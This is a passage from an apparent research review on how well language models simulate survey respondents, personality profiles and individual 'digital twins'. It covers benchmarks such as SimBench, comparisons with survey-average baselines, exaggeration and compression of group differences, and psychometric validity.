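Most early studies tested one or two models on one survey, which made their results hard to compare. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) puts 20 existing datasets into one multiple-choice format and tests 45 models on them. The datasets include opinion polls, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, gambles, factual quizzes and ratings of jokes. Participants came from more than 130 countries, but all questions are in English.

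The benchmark has two parts. The first has 7,167 test cases in which the prompt describes a dataset's participants as a whole, such as American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. The second has 6,343 cases in which the prompt names a group by a single trait, such as people aged 30 to 49. The cases in the second part come from OpinionQA and four large international surveys, the only datasets with enough people per group. Hu and colleagues left out combinations of traits because the groups would have been too small to measure.

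They score a model by how much closer it gets to people's answers than a uniform responder does:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q)/TV(P, U))

where TV is total variation distance, P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U the uniform one. A perfect match scores 100, a uniform answer scores 0, and anything worse is negative. For a group that splits 40/30/20/10, the uniform distance is 0.20. A model that answered 30/28/22/20 would have a distance of 0.12 and score 40. In practice, the researchers divide by the average uniform distance across a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people's answers are exactly uniform.

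The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 across the two parts of SimBench. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning before answering made little difference. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably do better, because SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 across eight models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

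Scores also varied widely by subject. The leading models did best on survey questions about attitudes and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. On Machiavellianism, conspiracy beliefs and humor, even these models often did worse than a baseline that gives every answer equal probability. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models reluctant to portray people who hold such views.

### Consensus and division

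Hu and colleagues examined how the effect of post-training varied with how much people disagreed on each question, using 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes/no question is roughly a 76/24 split. On more evenly divided questions, the base models scored higher.

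The researchers attribute this to two effects of post-training. It makes a model better at following the instruction to imitate a population, which they estimate improved the score by 6.46 points, and it narrows the model's answers, which worsened the score by 1.74.

This is consistent with the narrowing that other studies have found, but the base models' advantage on divided questions is only limited evidence of skill. As in the census experiments, near-uniform answers alone would produce it, and the best base model in SimBench scored only 15.90. The researchers also took base models' answers from the probabilities assigned to each option but asked post-trained models to state a distribution, so the comparison partly reflects this difference in method.

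### What naming a group does to the score

On the same questions, all five leading models scored lower when the prompt named a group than when it described the general population. The drop ranged from 1.27 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.61 for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasoned before answering. The size of the drop depended more on the kind of group than on the model.

| Trait in the prompt | Change in score |
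|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.17 |
| Employment | −3.03 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Marital status | −1.80 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

A model can ignore the gender label and lose very little when men and women answer a question in much the same way, so the small drop for gender doesn't show that models understand how the two differ. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so they regard these drops as an upper limit. Sampling noise may explain part of the drop for smaller groups.

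### The survey average as a baseline

A uniform responder, which gives every answer equal probability, is a weak baseline. When a survey's overall result is already available, using it as the guess for every group has proved hard to beat.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The prompts named groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey average for everyone.

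That result needs careful reading because a model's error for a group has two parts, its error about the public as a whole and its error about how groups differ. The survey average has no error of the first kind. The table shows an invented question on which two groups of equal size differ by 10 points.

| Estimate | Group A (%) | Group B (%) | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 55 | 65 | – | 10 |
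| Survey average for both groups | 60 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Model that is too low overall | 45 | 55 | 10 | 10 |
| Model that exaggerates | 45 | 75 | 10 | 30 |

The survey average has the smallest error, although it contains no information about groups. The model that is too low overall has a larger error, even though it gets the gap between groups exactly right. So a larger error than the survey average's doesn't prove that a model has no information about group differences. Ratto has separate evidence on that point, however, because the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

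*Population Fidelity* (2026) scores accuracy separately from how well models reproduce the differences between groups. In 157 of 164 test configurations, giving every group the survey average was at least as accurate as using the model's answers. The models' median score was 0.832 for accuracy but only 0.060 for reproducing the pattern of differences between groups. In 30 configurations, the correlation between simulated and real differences was zero or slightly negative. The lowest was −0.026, which suggests the models barely reproduced the pattern rather than reversing it.

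The baseline is unfair to models in one respect, because it uses the survey average, which someone simulating answers to a new question could get only by running a poll. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures accuracy by how many real group members a pollster would have to ask to do equally well. For party groups in new polls, the overall result alone was as accurate as asking 11 group members. Three open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, asked about each group without that result, were as accurate as asking between 3 and 6. For 20 groups in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes, the overall result was as accurate as asking 36 members, and the same models were as accurate as asking 5 to 8. Some larger models beat the party baseline when their prompt includes the real overall result.

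In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used a more demanding baseline, a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with a given set of demographic traits. They built the table from half of the respondents in each survey and tested it on people from the other half. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models predict those people's answers from the same traits.

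On ten GSS questions, the lookup table was right 58.9 percent of the time. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied with it, and a standard statistical model reached 62.2 percent. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8 percent of the time and the best language model 27.7 percent. Giving credit for near misses did not change the conclusion.

The lookup table was built from thousands of real answers to the same questions, while the models were given only a description of the person. The comparison is right for a company that already has such data. For a company asking a new question, the comparison shows how much information the traits contain, but no lookup table would be available.

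Chen and colleagues also found that a model can match the public well overall while misrepresenting groups within it. When asked for probabilities, the models came very close to the overall GSS distributions, with Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.011 to 0.023, where 0 is a perfect match. A company that checked only this figure would miss the errors for groups.

### Pew's test of simulated respondents

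In September 2026, Pew published its own test of silicon sampling, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026). The test used "digital twins", simulated respondents that each answer from a profile of a person. Smith and colleagues concluded that these synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, and the results varied by AI model.

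*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the field, describes what appears to be the same test. The researchers reproduced three recent questionnaires from Pew's American Trends Panel, with nearly 300 questions, and the simulated percentages missed the real ones by about 12 points on average. A random sample of 11 people would give about the same average error on a yes/no question that splits the public evenly.

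*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026) found that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal. One would expect near-universal answers from post-trained models.

Verasight, a commercial survey company, reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* In its experiment, GPT-4o-mini predicted the answers of 1,500 people from their demographic traits and party. The questions covered approval of Donald Trump, voting for Congress and a new proposal about housing and zoning. Verasight argues that models are particularly weak on new questions because they have little polling on them to learn from. Verasight and Pew both survey real people, so neither is neutral, but academic studies have found the same weaknesses with other surveys and models.

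### Compression and exaggeration

A model's simulated gap between groups can be smaller than the real gap (compression) or larger (exaggeration).

*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) reports that language models compress differences in opinion between groups. The researchers gave six models the profiles of 978 people from a national survey and compared the predicted answers with the real ones on 20 questions. The models overestimated concern in less concerned groups and underestimated it in more concerned ones. For example, if 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of another were worried about climate change, a model might predict 70 and 60 percent, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 10.

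Chen and colleagues mostly found exaggerated differences between groups. One World Values Survey question asks whether the government or individuals should be responsible for making sure people are provided for. Real answers differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a gap of 74 points. Its typical gap between groups was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey.

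They also calculated how much of the variation in answers a trait explains, as earlier researchers had done for countries. Political views explain only about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' real answers about confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent in the simulated answers. A marketing team relying on the simulation would conclude that trust in banks is sharply partisan, although among real Americans the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories.

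The more capable models still exaggerated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and on the World Values Survey the larger Llama model exaggerated more than the smaller one when each gave a single answer. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that greater capability alone will eliminate exaggeration.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

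Researchers disagree partly because they use "flatten" in two ways. Some mean that a model makes the simulated members of a group too alike, while others mean that it makes different groups too similar to each other. A model can do both. Making members of the same group too alike can also make a trait look more decisive, because if the simulated members of each group all agree, group membership explains all of the remaining variation.

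A model that always gives the most common answer in a person's group can compress the differences between groups on one question and exaggerate them on another. The table shows this for two invented yes/no questions, with the percentage of each group that answers "yes".

| Question | Real answers, A and B | Real gap | Simulated answers, A and B | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups on opposite sides of 50 percent | 60 and 40 | 20 | 100 and 0 | 100 |
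| Groups on the same side of 50 percent | 80 and 60 | 20 | 100 and 100 | 0 |

The real gap is 20 points on both questions, but the simulation shows total disagreement on one and complete agreement on the other. This could help explain why Ratto found that the direction of the error depended on the topic. If so, a study's overall result would depend partly on how many of its questions have groups on opposite sides of the midpoint.

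The single-answer prompt used by Chen and colleagues told models to predict how "this specific person" would answer from the profile alone. The best single guess is the most common answer in the person's group. If 60% of a group says "yes" and 40% says "no", a forecaster who knew the exact split would still answer "yes" for every member, and would appear to exaggerate the group's leaning. Some of the measured stereotyping may therefore come from the task. Running the same calculation on the answers from the lookup table would show how much.

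Small samples can also inflate the figures. The models answered for about 100 people per question, while the human figures came from the full surveys. If 99 people answered at random, seven political categories would still appear to explain about 6 percent of the variation (6/98). The typical excess on the GSS was between 3 and 10 percentage points, so some of it could be due to chance.

Neither objection explains the largest errors. Chance cannot turn 1.5 percent into 67 percent, and a good forecaster would usually give similar answers for political groups that hardly differ. Asking for a single answer is not the whole explanation, because the models also exaggerated when they gave probabilities for every option.

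The choice of labels probably matters as well. Shor and colleagues tested 18 models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study and found that the models relied heavily on a person's party, with much less sign that they used other traits accurately. A model that predicted mainly from party could exaggerate the gap between Democrats and Republicans while hiding differences between rich and poor members of the same party. Studies that label people by politics would then tend to find exaggerated differences, while studies that label them by income or race would find more compressed ones. This can't be a general rule, though, because Pew found that its twins exaggerated demographic differences.

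The topic of the questions also matters. Ratto found that models erased group differences in reports of daily experience, such as access to services, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity on other questions. One possible reason is that people write much more about how groups disagree than about who has trouble getting a service. Models may also reproduce familiar stereotypes when they have little other information.

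Models' tendency to avoid neutral answers could widen gaps further. On the vaccine safety question in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, 26 percent of people chose the neutral option, which the models avoided. The study cites earlier research that found most people who chose "neither agree nor disagree" had no opinion. A model that infers an opinion from every profile will assign these people to a side, and if it uses their party to choose the side, the parties will look further apart than they are.

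A researcher can't correct simulated gaps by shrinking or stretching them all by a fixed amount. Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction that worked for one model might make another worse. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 also misidentified which group was most extreme on a question in 50 percent of GSS comparisons and 72 percent of World Values Survey comparisons. Some of these mistakes are harmless because the top groups can be nearly tied, but in 28 percent of the World Values Survey comparisons the model showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real one was 10 or less.

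### Which groups models imitate worst

Studies also disagree about which groups models imitate worst. Santurkar and colleagues found that models matched people over 65 poorly. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* cites another study that found Generation Z among the groups models misrepresented most often. In the paper's own vaccine test, Republicans were the hardest group to imitate for two of the three models. Pew reported particular problems with Republicans and Black adults, and SimBench scores fell most for groups defined by religious practice. Across all questions, Ratto found lower accuracy for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work.

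*Population Fidelity* cites earlier work in which a model's error for a group depended mostly on how far the group was from the model's average answer, a pattern that may connect many of these results. If a model answers 55 percent for every group, and the real figures for three groups are 50, 60 and 80 percent, its errors are 5, 5 and 25 points. The third group looks "hardest to simulate" only because it is unusual. If a model's answers lean Democratic, Republicans will often be the distant group, but on another subject it might be the young or the very religious. Which groups appear badly simulated therefore depends partly on the survey's questions.

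Groups defined by more than one trait are harder to imitate. Shor and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. This is what one would expect if models rely on party stereotypes, because the stereotypes of Republicans and of Black voters suggest different opinions. Some advocates have suggested that simulated respondents could replace people whom pollsters struggle to reach, but that would require models to be accurate for less common groups.

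The climate study found a similar failure. The models assumed the same differences between men and women in every racial group. That pattern held among White and Hispanic Americans but not among Black Americans. Checking the results by gender alone, or by race alone, might not have revealed the error.

There is less evidence about small groups than about broad ones. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models flattened group differences in American survey data, but it examined only differences that the surveys could support statistically. It therefore left out many small groups and combinations of traits, and suggests that the flattening could be worse there. Researchers are thus least able to check simulations of the groups for which they would be most useful.

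### How the wording of a persona changes the answers

Rewording a persona can change a model's predictions even when the facts stay the same. Chen and colleagues rewrote each person's bulleted profile as a sentence beginning "a person with". On the GSS, this changed about 9 percent of the predictions made by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeating the original prompt changed only 2.6 percent of Haiku's predictions and 1.1 percent of Sonnet's.

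Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared several ways of prompting five open-weight models to adopt an identity. An interview format tended to reduce stereotyping and bring the models' answers closer to people's, as did replacing explicit labels with names that suggested a person's background. But a name is less exact than a label because it can suggest age, class and religion as well as ethnicity, so a researcher may no longer know which group the model is imitating.

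Shor and colleagues found that reordering the facts about each person in a model's prompt, without changing the wording, sometimes shifted the estimated share of the public that supported a policy by 10 percentage points or more. That is as large as many of the group differences these simulations are meant to measure, so researchers who use only one order can't tell whether a gap between groups comes from the people described or from the order of the facts. Randomizing the order for each simulated person would spread this error across groups and make it visible as variation between runs, although the average could still be wrong.

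## Personality scores and records of individual people

A label such as party or country usually comes from one question, but a personality score combines answers to dozens, so its meaning depends on how consistently those questions measure the same trait. Some researchers give a model hundreds of one person's answers to test whether it can predict what that person will say next.

### How a personality inventory turns answers into scores

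Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five traits:

- openness, or curiosity and a liking for new ideas
- conscientiousness, or organization and self-discipline
- extraversion, or sociability
- agreeableness, or trust and cooperation
- neuroticism, or a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions

Each trait is a continuous scale, and most people fall somewhere between the extremes.

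An inventory measures the traits by having people rate how accurately short statements describe them, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). Agreeing with "I start conversations" points to high extraversion. Statements such as "I don't talk a lot", where agreement points to low extraversion, are reverse-keyed, so the scorer replaces an answer x with 6 − x. The table shows an invented person's scores on four extraversion statements.

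| Statement | Answer | Reverse-keyed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am the life of the party | 2 | No | 2 |
| I start conversations | 4 | No | 4 |
| I don't talk a lot | 2 | Yes | 4 |
| I keep in the background | 3 | Yes | 3 |

The points add up to 13. The lowest possible total is 4 and the highest is 20, so on a scale from 0 to 1 this person scores (13 − 4)/(20 − 4), or 0.56. A scorer who forgot to reverse the last two answers would get 0.44. Reverse-keyed statements also keep respondents who agree with everything from getting high scores. Someone who answered 5 to all four statements would score 0.5, the middle of the scale. This is useful when the respondent is a model that favors one answer whatever the question.

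### Inventories filled in by volunteers

The largest personality datasets come from free online tests. The Open-Source Psychometrics Project has published answers from 1,015,342 people to a 50-statement inventory with ten statements per trait. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLMs to Emulate Realistic Human Personalities*, Klinkert, Buongiorno and Clark (2024) kept only complete tests with more than 300 milliseconds per answer, and only the first test from each internet address, which left 596,956 tests. The minimum time is lenient, since someone could click through the whole test in just over 15 seconds and still pass. The address rule also removes people who share a connection at home or at school.

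Klinkert and colleagues then sorted people into 20 personality profiles and drew equal numbers from each, for a final sample of 50,500. They gave models a profile's five trait scores as numbers and had them fill in the inventory. GPT-4's answers were closest to the intended profile 74 percent of the time, GPT-3.5's 32 percent, and those of two older Google models 5 percent, which is the chance rate. This mostly tests whether a model can translate trait scores back into the answers that produce them.

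*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) presents PAPI, a dataset built from 307,313 people who took two versions of another inventory online between 1998 and 2019. A model receives a person's answers to the 120-statement version and must predict their answers to the 300-statement version. Its score for each trait is the average absolute difference between its points and the person's, so 0 is perfect and a model that is always one step off scores 1. The longer version contains all the statements in the shorter one, so unless researchers remove the repeats, the model has already seen the answers to 40 percent of the test.

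Testing a model on 300,000 people would be slow, so Zhu and colleagues used an algorithm to group people with similar answers into 300 clusters and took the person nearest the center of each. These 300 test profiles cover a wide range of personalities, but a rare personality counts as much as a common one. A model's average score on them is therefore not its average score for all the volunteers, let alone for the public.

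The volunteers in PAPI have an average age of 25, and 60 percent are female. They include few older people and few people with little internet access, and the file has no information on income or social class that researchers could use to correct for this with weights. Willingness to answer hundreds of questions about oneself also probably depends on personality, which is a harder problem because weights could not fix it.

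### Dialogues labelled by trait

Inventory answers show little about how people with different personalities talk, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) created *BIG5-CHAT*, a set of 100,000 short dialogues labelled as high or low on one trait. They also wanted to avoid the circularity of describing a persona with phrases from an inventory ("you are the life of the party") and then testing the model with the same inventory.

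They started with 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores, divided the scores into high and low, and trained one "expert" model per trait to write in either style. They then took 10,000 social situations from a set of dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written. For each situation, a general model wrote a reply while an expert influenced its choice of words. At every step, the two models' raw scores for each possible next token were combined as

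z = z(general) + γ × z(expert)

where γ sets how strongly the expert influences the reply. Each situation received ten replies, one for the high and one for the low end of each trait.

The "high agreeableness" replies were generated by a model, not written by agreeable people. The label records the level the model was supposed to produce, which it sometimes missed. In a test on 1,000 posts, a classifier recognized the intended level in 80 percent of the texts from the expert models and 59 percent of those from GPT-4o-mini, which was only prompted. Guessing would be right about half the time. The classifier was trained on the same Facebook posts as the expert models, so it may favor texts that share the posts' superficial habits of wording. The people who wrote those posts had a median age of 22.

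Models trained on the dialogues gave extreme answers to personality tests. On a scale from 1 to 5, a version of Llama 3 70B scored 5.0 for conscientiousness when told to be high on the trait and 1.4 when told to be low. The middle half of people in Klinkert and colleagues' balanced sample scored between 2.7 and 4.0 on an equivalent scale, although they took a different test.

A person's score summarizes tendencies that usually last for years, whereas a single instruction can switch a model from one end of a trait to the other. The switch can affect accuracy as well as tone. After preference training on the dialogues, the same model answered 62.5 percent of math problems correctly in its low-neuroticism style and 22.1 percent in its high-neuroticism style. Supervised fine-tuning on the same dialogues produced a much smaller gap, 65.3 against 59.4 percent, so the size of the effect depends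 on the training method and is weak evidence about anxious people.

### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in a model

Psychologists expect a questionnaire to be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A common measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form it is

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

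where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. Six statements with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.72. If the correlation rises to 0.5, alpha rises to 0.86. A high alpha is normally good news, but respondents who treat six different statements as one question will also produce it.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had rated 68 statements about their performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. The same standards apply to these questionnaires as to Big Five ones. Each model answered as 100 of the employees, using a profile of each person with details such as age, education, role and how much change their workplace was going through.

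The models were very reliable by the usual measures. Their alpha was higher than the employees' in 79 percent of comparisons. When 31 of the models answered the questionnaires 20 times, their median reliability across repeats was 0.87, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people. But the models also used less of the scale. The typical spread of one respondent's answers was 0.79 points for models and 1.19 for people, so some of the models' consistency probably comes from giving similar answers to every question.

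Another test is factor analysis, which finds sets of statements that respondents tend to answer alike. It gives each statement a loading, or strength of association, on each underlying factor. Researchers can compare a model's loadings x with people's loadings y using Tucker's congruence coefficient,

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

which is 1 when the two patterns are the same. For the engagement questionnaire, the models averaged 0.86, which looks like a close match. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then randomly swapped the statements' labels, which should destroy any real match, and still got 0.76. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance by this test. The result for the performance questionnaire was much more convincing, with an average of 0.83 against 0.37 after swapping, and all 30 models with a usable solution beat chance. A questionnaire's structure can therefore carry over to models,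 but researchers need to check each one.

In the models' answers, two-thirds of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire were also too closely related to count as separate, compared with one-third in the employees' answers. This affects the conclusions a researcher would draw. Employees with positive attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their performance higher. The standardized effect of attitudes on performance through engagement was 0.16 in the human data and 0.42 in the median model. Seven similar indirect effects were not detectable among people, but four of them were significant in the models' pooled answers.

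Formulas fitted to answers simulated by language models usually predicted real employees' performance poorly. A formula that predicted performance from attitudes and engagement explained 28 percent of the variance when it was fitted to other employees' answers. Formulas fitted to simulated answers had an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average performance for every employee. Four models' answers produced formulas that matched the 28 percent, but the model with the best overall score was not one of them.

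That overall score combined five measures of similarity to the human data. The best model reached 0.81, while the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. A statistical generator with no language model, fitted to the other 163 employees' answers to the same questions, scored 0.82. Having those answers gave it an advantage, and a different weighting of the five measures would have put the best model ahead. The human data come from one small sample, three-quarters of it women, collected during the first pandemic lockdown. Memorization is unlikely to explain the scores, because no model could reproduce more than 4.7 percent of the Lithuanian statements nearly word for word.

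Questionnaires written for models may suit them better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) started with 240 such statements and found five stable factors, including responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity. None correlated reliably with the Big Five, although 25 models are too few to detect a moderate correlation. Direct statements and short scenarios meant to measure the same trait produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07.

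### Whether self-description predicts behavior

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether models behave as they describe themselves, for example whether a model that calls itself agreeable behaves agreeably. They gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five inventory, a self-regulation questionnaire and several behavioral tasks. One task measured whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. In another, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carried penalties.

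Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the direction found in people, which is close to chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in to the user.

This may be too harsh a test, because the Big Five predict specific behaviors weakly in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, much of the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models about the exact behavior to be tested, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. In people, stated intentions of this kind correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

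When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The Big Five's best correlations on those tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it (a correlation of −0.59). The researchers count this as a success, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it too. A skeptic could reply that a theory is hard to refute if both positive and negative correlations count as support for it.

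A model that can see its own questionnaire answers during a task may simply act to match them. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by moving the task to a separate conversation. The link between self-description and behavior held for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. Persona prompts made the self-descriptions more stable across conversations but did not make the behavior match them.

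Correlations in human research compare many people, but each of these compares about 54 runs of one model with different settings. If a model's trait scores hardly change between runs, even a real link with behavior would be difficult to detect. Even then, the personality score would be a poor label for how the model will act, because it would hardly vary and would predict nothing measurable.

### Digital twins built from a person's answers

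In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins like those in Pew's test. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, playing the role of each person's twin.

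The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers across all participants for each outcome.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
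| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy over demographics alone, but they did improve the correlation. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins based only on demographics might both answer 3, while twins that also use the extra answers might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the second pair shows who scored higher. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, since it corresponds to about 4 percent of the variance between people.

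No twin could reach an accuracy of 1, because people don't repeat their own answers exactly. Figures from an earlier test of Twin-2K-500 imply that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 0.82. The new studies asked different questions, but a twin's accuracy of 0.75 is probably closer to the practical limit than it looks. The low correlation is stronger evidence against the twins. It stayed low when the researchers tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the best version reaching 0.23.

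The five distortions Peng and colleagues describe include too little variation among the twins, whose answers were less spread out than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins relied on stereotypes too. A twin with the full record answered more like the version given only demographics (an average gap of 0.13) than like the real person (0.25). Some of that difference is expected, because both versions share the model's tendencies and a person's answers contain noise.

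The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The lack of spread in the twins' answers could partly explain the higher accuracy for moderates, since moderates' answers are probably closer to the model's usual ones.

Another distortion was ideological. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, accepted hiring algorithms more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. Finally, they were too rational and too well informed. They gave perfect answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and did not show the compromise effect, the tendency to choose a middle option. They strongly preferred preselected options in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because they had learned the published result.

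More recent evidence is more favorable to twins. The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 1,052 American adults. Each adult completed surveys and a two-hour interview with an AI, and most could be compared with their own answers two weeks later. On questions from the General Social Survey, twins given only demographics were right 60.4 percent of the time, hardly better than the 59.3 percent from always choosing the most common answer. Twins given both the interview and the surveys were right 72.8 percent of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time.

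Twins given the fuller record agreed with the person on 73 percent of answers and with a generic simulation, given no personal information, on 64 percent. Twins given only demographics were closer to the generic simulation, agreeing with it on 75 percent of answers and with the person on 61 percent. The fuller record also roughly halved the shortfall in the spread of answers and reduced the twins' reliance on stereotypes.

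The full record also improved the twins' Big Five scores, reducing their average error on a five-point scale from 0.65 with demographics alone to 0.47, compared with 0.30 for people retaking the test. The correlations were 0.73 with demographics alone and 0.86 with the full record, but they appear to compare the five traits within each person. A model would do well on that measure if it rated most people higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, as they rate themselves. The twins with only demographics had the same error as guessing the average for everyone, so these correlations can't be compared with the 0.20 in the earlier study.

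The two studies used different models, records and questions, so it is unclear which change helped most. The similarity between the record and the test probably matters. Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. In economic games played for real money, which resemble the interviews much less, the fuller record did not improve results, and the twins remained too rational.

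### Whether a twin needs the person's demographics

Twins usually receive demographic labels along with a person's earlier answers. *Necessary for What?* tested whether the labels add anything once the model has the answers. It used 1,000 respondents and 63 questions from an OpinionQA poll on economic inequality, and 1,513 respondents and 27 questions from a 2023 American survey on national identity. Eleven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters received eight of a person's answers and predicted the probability of each answer to another question. The study then added to the prompt the person's own 15 demographic details, a random respondent's details, or a profile from census data or an invented persona.

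The researchers scored individual predictions with the Brier score,

B = Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where pₖ is the predicted probability of option k, and yₖ is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that puts 70 percent on the right answer to a yes/no question scores 0.18. Adding a person's own demographics improved the median model's score by only 3 percent in the first survey and 1 percent in the second.

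Demographics also barely improved the models' estimates of the whole sample's opinions. Given only a person's earlier answers, the models missed the real distributions by 22 to 51 percentage points. Adding that person's demographics reduced the median model's error by less than 1 point, and adding another respondent's demographics helped about as much. A logistic regression fitted to other respondents' answers to the same questions missed by about 2 points.

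The labels affected how many of the real differences between groups the models reproduced. Only differences of at least 5 points were counted. The table gives the median model's results for the inequality poll.

| Details added to eight earlier answers | Real group differences reproduced (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| The person's own | 42 |
| A random respondent's | 12 |
| A census record | 13 |
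| An invented persona | 18 |

A person's own details nearly doubled the share of differences that the models reproduced, but most of this improvement came from the label and little from the person. Given those details and no earlier answers, the models still reproduced 40 percent of the differences. The researchers also took the answers produced with random respondents' details and regrouped them by the details in the prompt. The regrouped answers reproduced 36 percent of the differences, although those details belonged to someone else.

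For example, people earning at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside retirement accounts than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. After the incomes in the prompts were randomly reassigned, the median model's predictions showed a gap of 51 points when people were grouped by assigned income, and 2 points when they were grouped by actual income. The regression also used the labels, which isn't a mistake in itself, but it learned more from the earlier answers than the models did. With the same wrong labels, it reproduced 27 percent of the differences between people's real groups, compared with 12 percent for the median model.

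When given a person's own details, the median model reproduced 76 percent of differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22 percent of differences in attitudes. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say this. A twin that reproduces familiar income gaps may therefore still misstate what religious groups think.

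Larger models did better, and the best ones, including those available only through a company's interface, reproduced about 60 percent of the differences in the inequality poll, compared with 82 percent for the regression. The records in the other twin studies contain far more than eight answers, and models relied less on demographics as the number of answers grew.

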